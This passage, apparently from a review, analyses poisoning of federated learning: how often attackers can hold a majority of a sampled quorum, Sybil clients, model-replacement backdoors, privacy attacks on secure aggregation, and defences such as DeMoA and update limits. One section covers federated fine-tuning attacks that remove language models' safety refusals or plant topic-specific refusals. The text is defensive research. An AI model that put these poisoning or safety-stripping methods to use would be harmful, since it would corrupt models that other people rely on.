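Suppose 10% of 1,000 clients are malicious and take part half the time, while honest clients take part a tenth of the time. A typical round then has 50 malicious and 90 honest clients present, so the attackers' share is 36%. If the server draws five of those present and takes the median, the attackers' chance of control is about 25% per round, compared with 0.86% if all clients were equally available. This is about the same chance that equally available attackers would have with 35% of the clients, the share in the 2021 experiments.

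Attackers with 10% of the clients must take part more than nine times as often as honest clients to become a majority of the participants on average, and attackers with 1% must take part more than 99 times as often. Honest phones are available only when idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, but an attacker who writes the software can presumably take part far more often by reporting those conditions all day.

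Maric and Abbas point out that attackers who favour rounds with few participants can also predict those rounds from past participation.

The obvious remedy is to refuse to combine updates from a small quorum. Maric and Abbas tried a minimum of eight clients in a simulation where 3% of the 200 clients took part in a typical round and the server used the median. This removed the sudden jumps in error that attackers had caused, but it slowed training because most rounds had fewer than eight clients. Storing updates until at least eight had arrived restored most of the speed. A minimum of eight is still low, because if 15% of clients are malicious, a round of exactly eight contains four or more malicious clients, too many for the median to tolerate, about 2% of the time. For the 300 rounds they simulated, the formula from Allouah and colleagues gives a minimum of 37 clients.

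Some deployed systems limit how often a device can take part in training. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a timer in Google's keyboard training that keeps a phone from taking part again for a set period. For a Spanish model the period was 24 hours, and at least 313 rounds passed between any phone's successive appearances. The timer was meant to protect privacy, but a limit like this also stops a malicious phone from joining round after round. Because the timer runs on the phone, an attacker with modified software could presumably ignore it unless the server also tracked participation.

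### How many clients an attacker can hold

Researchers disagree about which shares of malicious clients are a practical concern. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case that the literature had exaggerated these shares, in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and published defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

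The proposed limits for phone-based systems are much lower, at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only falsify data and 0.01% for those who write their own updates. The second limit is lower because writing updates requires breaking into the device. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and modify them, rent access to already infected ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% or more of clients, but would probably also control the server, so any defence that relies on the server would fail.

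For a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million at $25 each. At that share, control by chance is practically impossible, even with five clients per round. The paper's limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions with experts, not measurements of how many phones attackers have held. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

A percentage of all installations can also mislead, because Google did not train one model on all its users. Xu and colleagues describe a separate model for each combination of language and country, with estimated populations between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices. An attacker who enrolled 100,000 phones in the smallest of these populations would control 11% of it, compared with 0.01% of all installations.

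Large rounds would still have protected a system that used the median. If 11% of phones were malicious, a random quorum of 6,500, the size Google used, would contain about 715 malicious phones, give or take a few dozen. Even if 45% were malicious, the chance of a malicious majority would be less than one in a hundred trillion per round. In systems like this, attackers need to control close to half of the participants before random selection has a realistic chance of giving them a majority.

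If the server uses plain averaging, larger quorums are instead more vulnerable, because a single malicious client can defeat it. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a quorum of 6,500 contains at least one of them in 48% of rounds, while a quorum of five does so in 0.05%. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, larger rounds also made attacks on averaging more damaging. Google's keyboard training did average updates, but it first limited the size of each one, so one phone in 6,500 could move the result only slightly.

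Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference for aggregation rules other than averaging. This is consistent with Allouah and colleagues' results because the test used 1% malicious clients. At that share, even a quorum of five has a malicious majority only once in 100,000 rounds, so a larger quorum could hardly help. Shejwalkar and colleagues reasoned that the expected share of malicious clients is the same whatever the size of the round. That is true, but controlled quorums occur when the actual share departs from the expected one.

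They measured damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, with and without an attack. A model that trained normally for 2,000 rounds and was ruined in the next would seem unharmed by this measure. Their conclusion that simple defences are enough therefore applies to attackers who try to hold a model's accuracy down throughout training, and is little evidence about an attacker who waits for a single favourable round.

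More recent papers have repeated the criticism. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, call shares of 10% to 25% unrealistic for an app with billions of users. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, accept 1% to 10% as practical, which is at least a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for attackers who write their own updates. Chen and colleagues also found that attacks became less stable, and often weaker, under conditions closer to real use. *XFED* (2026), an attack paper, still tests shares from 1% to 30%, with 10,000 clients, 100 of them in each round.

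Chen and colleagues consider a system of 100 clients that draws ten per round. They calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. This is a fair objection to attacks that need a strong presence in every round, but an attacker who needs it only once can compromise far fewer clients. With ten compromised, about one round in 122 includes at least four of them, which is enough to break Krum's guarantee. Breaking the median's guarantee takes at least five, which happens about once in 1,500 rounds.

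They make a similar point about attacks that last several rounds. A client that the server picks a tenth of the time has only a one in 100,000 chance of being picked in five given consecutive rounds. Again, this does not stop an attacker who needs only one round.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and listed a defence against poisoning for only three: IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, an academic project. Most of the others relied on some form of averaging. If an operator uses an averaging platform without changing its defaults, a single malicious client may be enough to poison the model, so an attacker may not need a majority.

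### Fake clients

The low estimates all depend on real devices being hard to take over. An attacker may be able to avoid this difficulty by registering many fake clients, which is called a Sybil attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems are protected against such attacks. They argue that if someone could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

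*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces much of the dispute to whether attackers are assumed to compromise real clients or add fake ones. One line of research assumes that they compromise less than 1% of real clients, and another assumes that they add fake clients until more than 10% of all clients are fake. Each assumption can be realistic for a different system. Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have protections against fake devices, while an app built on third-party software may have none. If a model is trained on the users of a social network, its clients include any fake accounts on that network.

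Fake clients are cheap because the attacker doesn't need to buy phones. One computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and the attacker fully controls each copy. To make up a share $q$ of all clients when $H$ are honest, an attacker must add $qH/(1-q)$ fakes. For 10,000 honest clients, that is about 1,100 fakes for a 10% share and 5,400 for 35%. An attacker who adds more than 10,000 controls a majority of all clients, and larger quorums then make matters worse because they are more likely to have a malicious majority too.

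Fake clients hold no real data, which makes it harder for them to produce updates that look honest or help the attacker. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a workaround in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image-generating model on their data, and gives the fake clients synthetic examples. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes a single malicious client that creates Sybil clients to amplify its influence, and criticises earlier Sybil attacks for having to share clients' data.

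A limit such as 0.01% on the attackers' share has no basis in a training network that anyone can join, because it was derived from the difficulty of breaking into phones. In an open network, the share depends on how hard or expensive it is to create each new identity and on how many honest participants there are. Requiring a deposit or verified hardware makes identities harder to create, while requiring only an email address adds little difficulty.

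*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares robust aggregation with an identity check. It scores each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ten Sybils sent updates trained on reversed labels and formed a consistent majority. Every robust rule then scored between 0.11 and 0.25, meaning the model usually ranked positive cases below negative ones. FoolsGold still scored 0.89 because it gave little weight to clients with similar updates, but Sybils that vary their updates can evade it.

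The identity check rejected every Sybil in every round, and the model scored 0.873, against 0.874 without an attack. With the Sybils excluded, even plain averaging was enough. But the check could not protect against a genuine member. When the largest legitimate client reversed its own labels, two of three runs ended close to normal and the third fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

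## What an attacker gains from a controlled round

An attacker who controls a quorum chooses one update to the shared model, and can use it to wreck the model, plant a hidden fault in it, or remove a property that its owner never tests. If the server is also dishonest, a quorum full of malicious clients can expose an honest client's private data.

### Loss of training

Suppose a server takes the median of five clients' updates, and three of the clients are colluding. If all three send the negative of the model's current parameters, the new parameters are all zero. That single round erases all previous training, and the model gives the same answer to every input.

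Otsuka and colleagues tested how training fares when malicious clients form a majority by chance. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Five of the 25 clients were malicious. Each client had a 10% chance of joining a round, so a typical round had two or three clients. Two standard training methods collapsed in the first of 1,000 planned epochs (passes through the data).

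Both methods used centered clipping instead of plain averaging. This robust rule limits how far any one client can pull the result away from that of the previous round. The attackers could not choose the combined update freely, but training still failed.

With these numbers, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7.4% of rounds, or once every 13 or 14 rounds on average, which is consistent with the speed of the collapse.

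A second test, on handwritten digits with 50% participation, is harder to interpret. Otsuka and colleagues report a malicious majority in the third epoch, within about 90 rounds, and a collapse by the fourth. At that participation rate, a malicious majority should occur only once in about 2,200 rounds, so the runs were unlucky or the sampling differed from the description. The published curves for the two methods stop at the first malicious majority, when the guarantee failed, so they don't show how badly the model performed afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues' own method, which also counts the latest updates from absent clients, kept training in most settings.

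An owner who measures accuracy after every round would notice a collapse immediately and could restore a saved copy of the model, losing a few rounds of work. But the attackers would still be present, and if they control nearly one round in four, as in the 2021 experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, they can soon cause another collapse.

### Loss of correct behaviour

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures lack the trigger, the mark or other feature that sets it off.

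One way to install a backdoor in a single round is model replacement, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, trace to Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker downloads the current model $w^t$ and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples until it becomes the model the attacker wants, $X$. If the server averages updates and gives the attacker's client a weight of $\alpha_m$, the client sends

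$$\delta_m = \frac{X - w^t}{\alpha_m}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^{t+1} = X + \sum_{k \ne m} \alpha_k \delta_k.$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new model ends up close to $X$. In the sandal experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, the malicious client multiplied its update by ten for the same reason.

The enlarged update is easy to notice, and a server can weaken the attack by limiting the size of updates. Attackers who control a quorum under the median don't need to enlarge their updates. If three of five clients send $X - w^t$ unscaled, the median equals their update and the new model is exactly $X$. Adding a backdoor to a nearly finished model may not change it much, so these updates need not be unusually large.

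Honest clients then continue training the altered model. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines why this often fails to repair it. In its experiment, a set of clothing pictures was spread over 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round, and the attackers tried to make the model mislabel particular pictures. The median and the trimmed mean protected the model far less well once five of the ten devices were malicious, which agrees with the theory, since the median tolerates at most four out of ten. The wrong labels then persisted through later rounds without attackers.

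Sun and colleagues explain this by following the damage $d_t$, the difference between the model as it would have been without the attack and the model as it is. For one honest client taking one training step, their estimate reduces to

$$d_t \approx (I - \eta H)\, d_{t-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the client's loss curves in each direction. If the curvature in the direction of the damage is $\lambda$, each step multiplies the damage by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, the damage shrinks by a tenth at every step and is almost gone after 100 steps, but with a curvature of zero it never shrinks. Honest clients have no triggered pictures, so their loss may be just as low with the backdoor as without it, in which case their training would not tend to remove it.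 In the experiments, $H d_t$ was close to zero whenever an attack was effective.

In *FL-WBC*, honest clients counter the attack by adding noise in these flat directions, which removed its effect within five rounds. Sun and colleagues argue that no defence at the server can repair the model efficiently, because the server has no access to the clients' Hessians. They overlook that a server can restore a model saved before the attack if it knows when the attack happened.

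More recent backdoors last longer. Zhu and colleagues limited the attacker to one client and a few rounds. Conventional backdoors typically faded 100 to 200 rounds after the attacker left, while theirs still worked after 1,000. Their method makes images with the trigger produce nearly the same internal features as real images of the target class, so honest training that preserves the class presumably preserves the backdoor too.

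*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, under a defence called FLAME. After the malicious clients left at round 400, two older backdoors gradually weakened, while a newer one stayed strong. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which tests attacks on surveillance systems, backdoor success rates fell quickly until they reached 40%, then lingered below that level for hundreds of rounds. The most persistent backdoor had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds, and that rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

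The attackers in these tests could control more than one round, and in one test they controlled 400, so a backdoor may not last as long after a single controlled round. However, attackers may not need it to. If 10% of clients are malicious and the server takes the median of updates from five clients each round, attackers control one round in 117 on average. Even a conventional backdoor would often survive until the next controlled round, when they could renew it.

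### Loss of privacy

A client's update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, note that one can sometimes learn individual words a person has typed from that person's latest update. Their protocol is the standard form of secure aggregation. It hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum:

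1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers, called a mask.
2. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. The server adds up everything it receives. The masks cancel, leaving the true sum.

For example, two clients with updates of 0.9 and 1.1 might agree on a mask of 50. They send 50.9 and −48.9, which add up to 2.0. Without knowing the mask, the server learns nothing about a client's update from the number that client sends.

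Phones often drop out partway through, leaving masks that nothing cancels, so each client splits its secrets into shares and gives one share of each secret to every other client. Any $t$ shares rebuild a secret, while $t-1$ reveal nothing about it. If a client drops out, the others release their shares of the key to its paired masks. If it stays, they release their shares of a second mask it added on its own. The server must never obtain both secrets for the same client, because together they reveal its update.

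TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* defines the collusion threshold as the largest number of users who can collude with the server without breaking the privacy guarantee. Counting shares gives the threshold for this protocol. Suppose there are 100 clients and $t$ is 67. If the server follows the protocol but pools what it learns with colluding clients, it needs 67 of them to rebuild a missing secret, so the collusion threshold is 66.

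A server needs fewer accomplices if it lies to clients. It can tell some honest clients that the victim has dropped out and others that the victim is still there, so that each group releases a different secret. To prevent this, the protocol has clients sign the list of those who remain, and each list needs at least $t$ signatures. With $t = 67$, two contradictory lists need 134 signatures. An honest client signs only once, but an accomplice can sign both lists, so 100 clients, $c$ of them accomplices, can supply $100 + c$ signatures. The server therefore needs at least 34 accomplices.

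If every client but one colludes with the server, no choice of $t$ protects the remaining client. The colluders can subtract their own updates from the sum, which leaves the victim's update. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this is true of any practical scheme that computes a sum, including its own.

Exposing a client is harder than controlling the median, because in a quorum of five it takes four malicious clients to isolate one honest update but only three to control the median. With the client numbers in the 2021 experiments, a quorum contains exactly four malicious clients by chance in 4.8% of rounds, and three or more in 23.4%. If the server uses plain averaging and adds no noise, the four may not need its help. They can work out the combined update by comparing the next model with the last one, and then subtract their own contributions.

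A malicious server can isolate one user's update because it chooses who takes part. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning*, describe a server that selects one real user and fills every other place with fake clients. The fake clients send zeros, so the sum is the real user's update. The attack also weakens distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a little random noise and only the combined noise is meant to be enough to protect users. If 100 clients should share the noise equally and only one adds its part, the noise has a tenth of the intended standard deviation. The server also alters the model beforehand so that the update reveals more of the user's data. Boenisch and colleagues reconstructed both images and text in this way.

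This attack exposes one user per malicious round, and the server can behave honestly the rest of the time. The attacker must be able to add hundreds of fake devices and control which devices are selected, which in practice means the operator or a few of its employees. Boenisch and colleagues consider this realistic, partly because Google researchers once placed 189 fake devices in the company's keyboard training.

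Bonawitz and colleagues anticipated that a server might invent clients, so the version of their protocol for malicious servers relies on a public registry where clients record their identities. The protection this gives depends on how well the registry checks who can join. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also points out that a malicious server could favor real devices it had already compromised.

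*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that secure aggregation is insecure against a fully malicious server unless clients can rely on a trusted third party. That conclusion is sound, but the paper goes too far in also calling the technique unnecessary. Secure aggregation still prevents an operator who follows the rules from collecting individual updates that a thief or a later owner might misuse.

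This protection also makes poisoning easier, because a server that receives only the sum of the updates can average them but cannot use the median or Krum. Honest clients can limit the size of their updates before masking them, but a malicious client can skip that step. Boenisch and colleagues mention later versions of the protocol that better resist manipulated updates.

### Loss of a property nobody measures

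Owners usually judge a model by how well it does its main task, and an attack can remove another property of the model without hurting that performance. The clearest examples come from language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. In federated fine-tuning, several parties adapt such a model to their own conversations. They usually leave the original model unchanged, train a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter, and send only these weights to the server.

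Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server picked three clients per round. The malicious clients only trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which another language model had written. An automated judge rated the model's responses to harmful requests. The share rated safe fell from 66% to 11%, while the score for ordinary helpfulness stayed at 4.19.

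Robust aggregation barely helped, with a safe share of 14% using the median and 17% using Krum. Ye and colleagues attribute this to honest and malicious updates being similar, since both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. In a related test, the malicious updates did not form a visible cluster.

The size of the quorum may also have contributed. With three malicious clients among ten, 22 of the 120 possible quorums of three have a malicious majority, so the attackers would have controlled the median in about 18 of the 100 rounds. Krum's guarantee does not hold with even one malicious client in a quorum of three. The experiment cannot separate the effect of similar updates from the effect of controlled rounds.

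*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Under plain averaging, two malicious clients out of ten cut the safe share from 76% to 21%, while the helpfulness score rose slightly. The paper also showed that malicious updates can be told apart from honest ones. With three malicious clients, a simple classifier trained in advance on labelled updates of both kinds helped keep the safe share at 77%. The classifier was tested on the same kinds of attack data it was trained on, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

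Attackers can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients taught a federated model to refuse questions on a topic of their choice, and refusals rose with the share of clients that were malicious. General safety and helpfulness began to decline when that share reached 20%. Such a model could pass a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because testers wouldn't think to ask about the chosen topic.

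In these experiments, the malicious clients could attack throughout training. One controlled round might be enough to compromise the model's safety, since training changes only the adapter and a malicious majority can replace all of it under median aggregation. Later honest rounds would not necessarily restore that safety, because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safety training even without an attack.

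The owner can repair the model afterwards if they know what is missing. Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune the finished model on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary answers, which raised the share of safe answers from 11% to 83%. An owner who did not suspect a loss of safety would have had no reason to do this. A loss of resistance to adversarial examples is just as easy to overlook, because accuracy on unaltered pictures does not measure that resistance.

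### Detection and the number of rounds

| Loss | When the owner would probably notice | Controlled rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | At the next accuracy test | One, but more to keep the model from recovering |
| Correct behaviour | When someone finds or uses the trigger | One to install a backdoor, more if it fades |
| Privacy | Possibly never | One per victim, with all other clients colluding |
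| An unmeasured property | When someone tests for it or it causes harm | Perhaps one, though the experiments allowed many |

An attacker who wants to plant a hidden fault does best to attack late in training. Honest updates are small by then, so they disturb a replacement model less, and fewer rounds remain in which the fault could fade. The owner is also about to release the model. An attacker who only wants to stop training can attack at any time, but gains little from a single round if the owner keeps saved copies of the model.

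Once someone has discovered a backdoor's trigger, the owner can also test it on each saved copy of the model and return to the last clean one. Saved copies don't help a user whose data the attackers have already reconstructed.

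## Defences that work when most of a round is malicious

A larger quorum makes malicious control rarer, but it does not help once attackers control a round. The swapping proof shows that no defence can then work from the current updates alone. The server also needs information from earlier rounds, a limit on how large an honest update can be, trusted data, or something similar. Or it can train many models on different clients and combine their predictions by vote.

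### Remembering absent clients

If 10% of all clients are malicious, they will occasionally hold three of the five places in a quorum. A server can keep the malicious share at 10% even in those rounds by storing each client's latest contribution and combining the stored contributions with the fresh ones. Earlier methods such as FedVARP stored contributions to compensate for clients that are often offline, but Maric and Abbas point out that these methods assume nobody attacks.

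Otsuka and colleagues adapted the idea to malicious clients in a method called DeMoA, for "delayed momentum aggregation". The server stores a momentum for each client, which is a running total of its gradients in which older ones count for less. In each round, the server picks every client independently with probability $p$, and client $i$'s momentum becomes

$$m_i^{t} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\, m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_i^{t} & \text{if the server picked client } i,\\ (1-\alpha p)\, m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

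Here $g_i^t$ is the client's new gradient, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. Clients that take part compute their own momentum, so a malicious one can send whatever it likes. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule to the momenta of all $n$ clients, present or absent, and moves the model by a small multiple $\eta$ of the result:

$$x^{t} = x^{t-1} - \eta\, \mathrm{Agg}(m_1^{t}, \dots, m_n^{t}).$$

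Suppose there are seven clients, two of them malicious, and the server picks both malicious clients and one honest one. For one parameter, the honest client sends 1.1 and the malicious clients each send −9. The attackers are a majority of the quorum, so the median is −9. But the server also holds values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 from the four absent clients. If $\alpha p$ is 0.1, it shrinks these to 0.81, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.08. The median of all seven values is then 0.9, close to the honest clients' original values.

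The server could instead shrink only the values of clients that took part, by a larger amount, and leave absent clients' values unchanged. The expected result would be the same, but each client's stored value would depend more on how often the server happened to pick that client. Shrinking every value by the same amount removes that source of randomness.

Momentum also guards against a slower attack. Even when there are fewer malicious clients than the defence can tolerate, they can send updates that are slightly wrong but no more unusual than honest updates computed on small batches of data. If they repeat the same error every round, it adds up. Momentum averages updates over many rounds, which makes the honest contributions less noisy and leaves less room to hide such errors.

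In the tests where the two standard methods collapsed, DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. It did poorly with some aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the combination of participation rate and malicious share, which exceeded what those rules could tolerate. They tried five attacks, including one in which malicious clients copy an honest client, but left attacks designed to target stored momentum to future work.

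The mathematical guarantee covers much smaller malicious shares than the experiments did. It requires the overall malicious share $q$ to satisfy

$$q < \min\left(\frac12,\ \frac{1}{60c\,\big(B^2 + \alpha(1-p)\big)}\right),$$

where $c$ measures the error of the aggregation rule and $B$ how strongly the clients' gradients disagree. Otsuka and colleagues work through a simple case with $c = 10$, $B = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. If a tenth of the clients take part in each round, the limit is then one malicious client in 540, or about 0.19%. They call the condition mild because the limit never falls below one in 600, however few clients take part. But the experiments had one malicious client in five, roughly a hundred times the limit in this example. A smaller $\alpha$ would loosen the condition, but with the same $c$ and $B$ it would have to be below 0.01 to cover a 20% share, and the experiments used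 0.9. The good results at 20% are therefore evidence from five attacks, not a consequence of the theorem.

The server must also recognise each returning client and store a full-sized vector for it. For a model with ten million parameters at four bytes each, that is 40 megabytes per client. The total is trivial for 25 hospitals but would be 340 terabytes for the 8.5 million phones that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model. Recognising individual phones also conflicts with the anonymity Google wanted for them, and secure aggregation would hide the individual contributions that DeMoA stores.

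Old contributions are useful only if the model has not changed much since the client sent them. Allouah and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that, in a large system, the server may pick each client too rarely for reusing its earlier gradients to help. Google's Japanese model, for example, was trained in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, which provided 19.5 million places, or about 2.3 for each phone that contributed. Most stored values would have been hundreds of rounds old, and a phone that had never taken part would have had none. DeMoA's theorem avoids this by requiring every client to take part in the first round, which is feasible for 25 clients but not for millions of phones.

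DeMoA therefore suits systems with a modest number of known clients that take turns. In such systems, it counts each client once, however often that client takes part, so attackers gain no extra votes by joining more often than honest clients or by favouring small rounds. They still gain some advantage because their contributions are fresher than those of honest clients. DeMoA gives no protection if fake clients outnumber real ones in the whole population.

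### Limiting each step

A server could cap the damage from a controlled quorum if it knew how large an honest update could be. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on update size from how far the model has just moved. If the model has barely changed since the last round, an honest client's gradient should have barely changed either.

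Their method is called Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. The server keeps an estimate $g$ of the gradient and corrects it a little at a time:

1. The server moves the model from $x^k$ to $x^{k+1} = x^k - \gamma g^k$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
2. In most rounds, it picks a small quorum. Each client computes how much its gradient has changed between the last two versions of the model and sends only this change.
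3. The server shortens any change longer than a limit $\lambda$, combines the changes with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.
4. With a small probability $p$, the server instead picks a much larger sample. These clients send complete gradients, and the server uses a robust combination of them to replace its old estimate.

(In this method $p$ is the chance of a large round, not the chance that a client takes part.) The limit in the main theorem is

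$$\lambda_{k+1} = 2L\,\|x^{k+1} - x^{k}\|,$$

where $L$ is the most that a gradient can change per unit of distance. An honest change is at most half this limit, unless the client has compressed it to save bandwidth, so the shortening mainly affects attackers.

The formula also bounds the harm from one wholly malicious round. The model's last move had length $\gamma\|g^k\|$, so the limit is $2\gamma L\|g^k\|$. If the aggregation rule's output is never longer than its longest input, attackers can change the estimate by at most that amount. For example, if $\gamma L$ is 0.01, they can alter the next step by at most 2% of the length of the last one, however large the numbers they send. The limit tightens as training settles and the steps become shorter.

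However, the damage can build up, because later small rounds only add changes to the estimate and leave any error from attackers in place. Attackers who controlled 35 small rounds in a row, and lengthened the step by 2% in each, could double its length. The large rounds are meant to remove such errors.

A large round has to be safe even if every malicious client in the population takes part, so the sample must contain more than twice as many clients as there are attackers. The 2021 experiments by Zizzo and colleagues had 175 malicious clients out of 500, so a large round would need at least 351 clients. Running one such round in every hundred would add only about 3.5 clients per round on average. Reaching 351 of 500 clients at once may still be difficult, and in a population of a million phones with 10% malicious, the server would need more than 200,000. A smaller random sample would usually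 have an honest majority too, but the proof does not cover samples that happen to lack one.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against a "shift-back" attack, in which malicious clients behave honestly until they form a majority of the quorum, then all send the update that would return the model to its starting point. The setting was otherwise easy, with a simple classifier and 20 clients that had access to the same data. Five clients were malicious and four clients took part in each round, so malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about 3% of rounds. This was enough to keep the model near its starting point without the limit, but with the limit the model converged to the exact solution. On handwritten digits spread unevenly over 20 clients, neither of the two robust rules shown withstood the attack without the limit.

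Allouah and colleagues object that the remaining error can be large when clients hold different data, because its upper bound is proportional to $1/p$. In a large round, honest clients compute the gradient on all their data instead of a small batch. To keep the total computation comparable with ordinary training, $p$ has to be about one over the number of examples each client holds. For clients with 1,000 examples, the bound is then about 1,000 times larger than with $p = 1$. The largest step size the main theorem allows also shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$, which slows training. The error term disappears if all honest clients have the same loss function, as they did in the simple classifier test.

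Otsuka and colleagues add that such large batches are inefficient in deep learning. Malinovsky and colleagues accept that their way of reducing noise does not work well for neural networks, so for those they applied the limit to ordinary momentum training instead, which has no convergence proof with this limit. Nobody knows $L$ for a neural network either, so someone has to tune the limit by hand, and a limit that is too low also shortens honest updates. Otsuka and colleagues tried three settings, but without attackers the tuned method still had the lowest accuracy of the four methods they compared. Under attack it avoided the immediate collapse of the two standard methods, but with unevenly distributed data it was unstable and sometimes failed completely. Otsuka and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Malinovsky and colleagues had also warned that other attacks might hurt a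 method with clipping more than one without it.

### Checking updates against trusted data

A server that has genuine examples of its own can use them to screen the clients' models. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, in which the server computes each submitted model's loss on those examples, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group.

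Suppose two honest clients submit models with losses of 0.30 and 0.34, and three malicious clients submit models with losses of 1.9, 2.2 and 2.6. The server averages the two honest models, even though honest clients are the minority. The server does not need the number of malicious clients in advance.

Kritharakis and colleagues sketch why one honest client is enough, for a server that keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true loss and $f_S$ the loss on the server's data, and suppose that they never differ by more than $e$. If the server selects $\hat{x}$ and $x_h$ is any honest client's model, then

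$$f(\hat{x}) \le f_S(\hat{x}) + e \le f_S(x_h) + e \le f(x_h) + 2e.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ has the lowest loss on the server's data. The selected model may come from an attacker, but its true loss is at most $2e$ above the honest model's. The argument does not directly cover the average of a whole low-loss group, because averaging two good neural networks can produce a worse one.

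In the experiments, five of ten clients became malicious at round 15 of 50. With loss-based selection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 65% under all three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack. With median aggregation, it fell to 33% when attackers changed the labels of their data and to 2% when they reversed the signs of their updates. Multi-Krum did as well as loss-based selection on CIFAR-10, but on handwritten digits with changed labels it reached 50%, compared with 98% for loss-based selection.

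These attackers were weaker than those in a controlled quorum, because each acted alone and none tried to pass the loss check. The server also had plenty of trusted data for the check. For CIFAR-10, it had 5,000 images, as many as each client had for training.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two groups with a ranking of the models by their loss on trusted data. The server starts with the best model and keeps averaging in the next best for as long as the average improves on that data. The result is always at least as good on the trusted data as the best single model, which closes the gap in the earlier argument.

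With eight of ten clients malicious and changing their labels, FedGreed kept 97% accuracy on handwritten digits when the honest clients' data was mildly uneven, while median aggregation got less than 1%. With very uneven data, FedGreed fell to 68%. On CIFAR-10, with very uneven data and only three malicious clients adding random noise to their updates, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. An honest client that has seen few of the ten classes can produce a model that does badly on the server's balanced data, so its loss may be no lower than that of a noisy update.

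Both papers have every client take part in every round and leave smaller samples to future work. The check uses only the current models, so it could presumably work on a sampled quorum that contains at least one honest client. In the 2021 experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, however, all five clients in a quorum would be malicious about once in 200 rounds. To guard against this, *FedGreed* suggests that the server train a model on its own trusted data and enter it as an extra honest client.

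A more basic limitation is that the check protects only what the server measures, so a nearly finished model with a backdoor may pass it. DeMoA's protection does not depend on the attacker's aim in this way, because it outvotes malicious contributions without measuring their quality.

### Adding updates to the quorum

Servers often lack suitable test data. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) point out that a server can hardly know how its clients' data is distributed, and that collecting examples could defeat federated learning's purpose of protecting privacy. Their alternative, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates before taking the median or trimmed mean.

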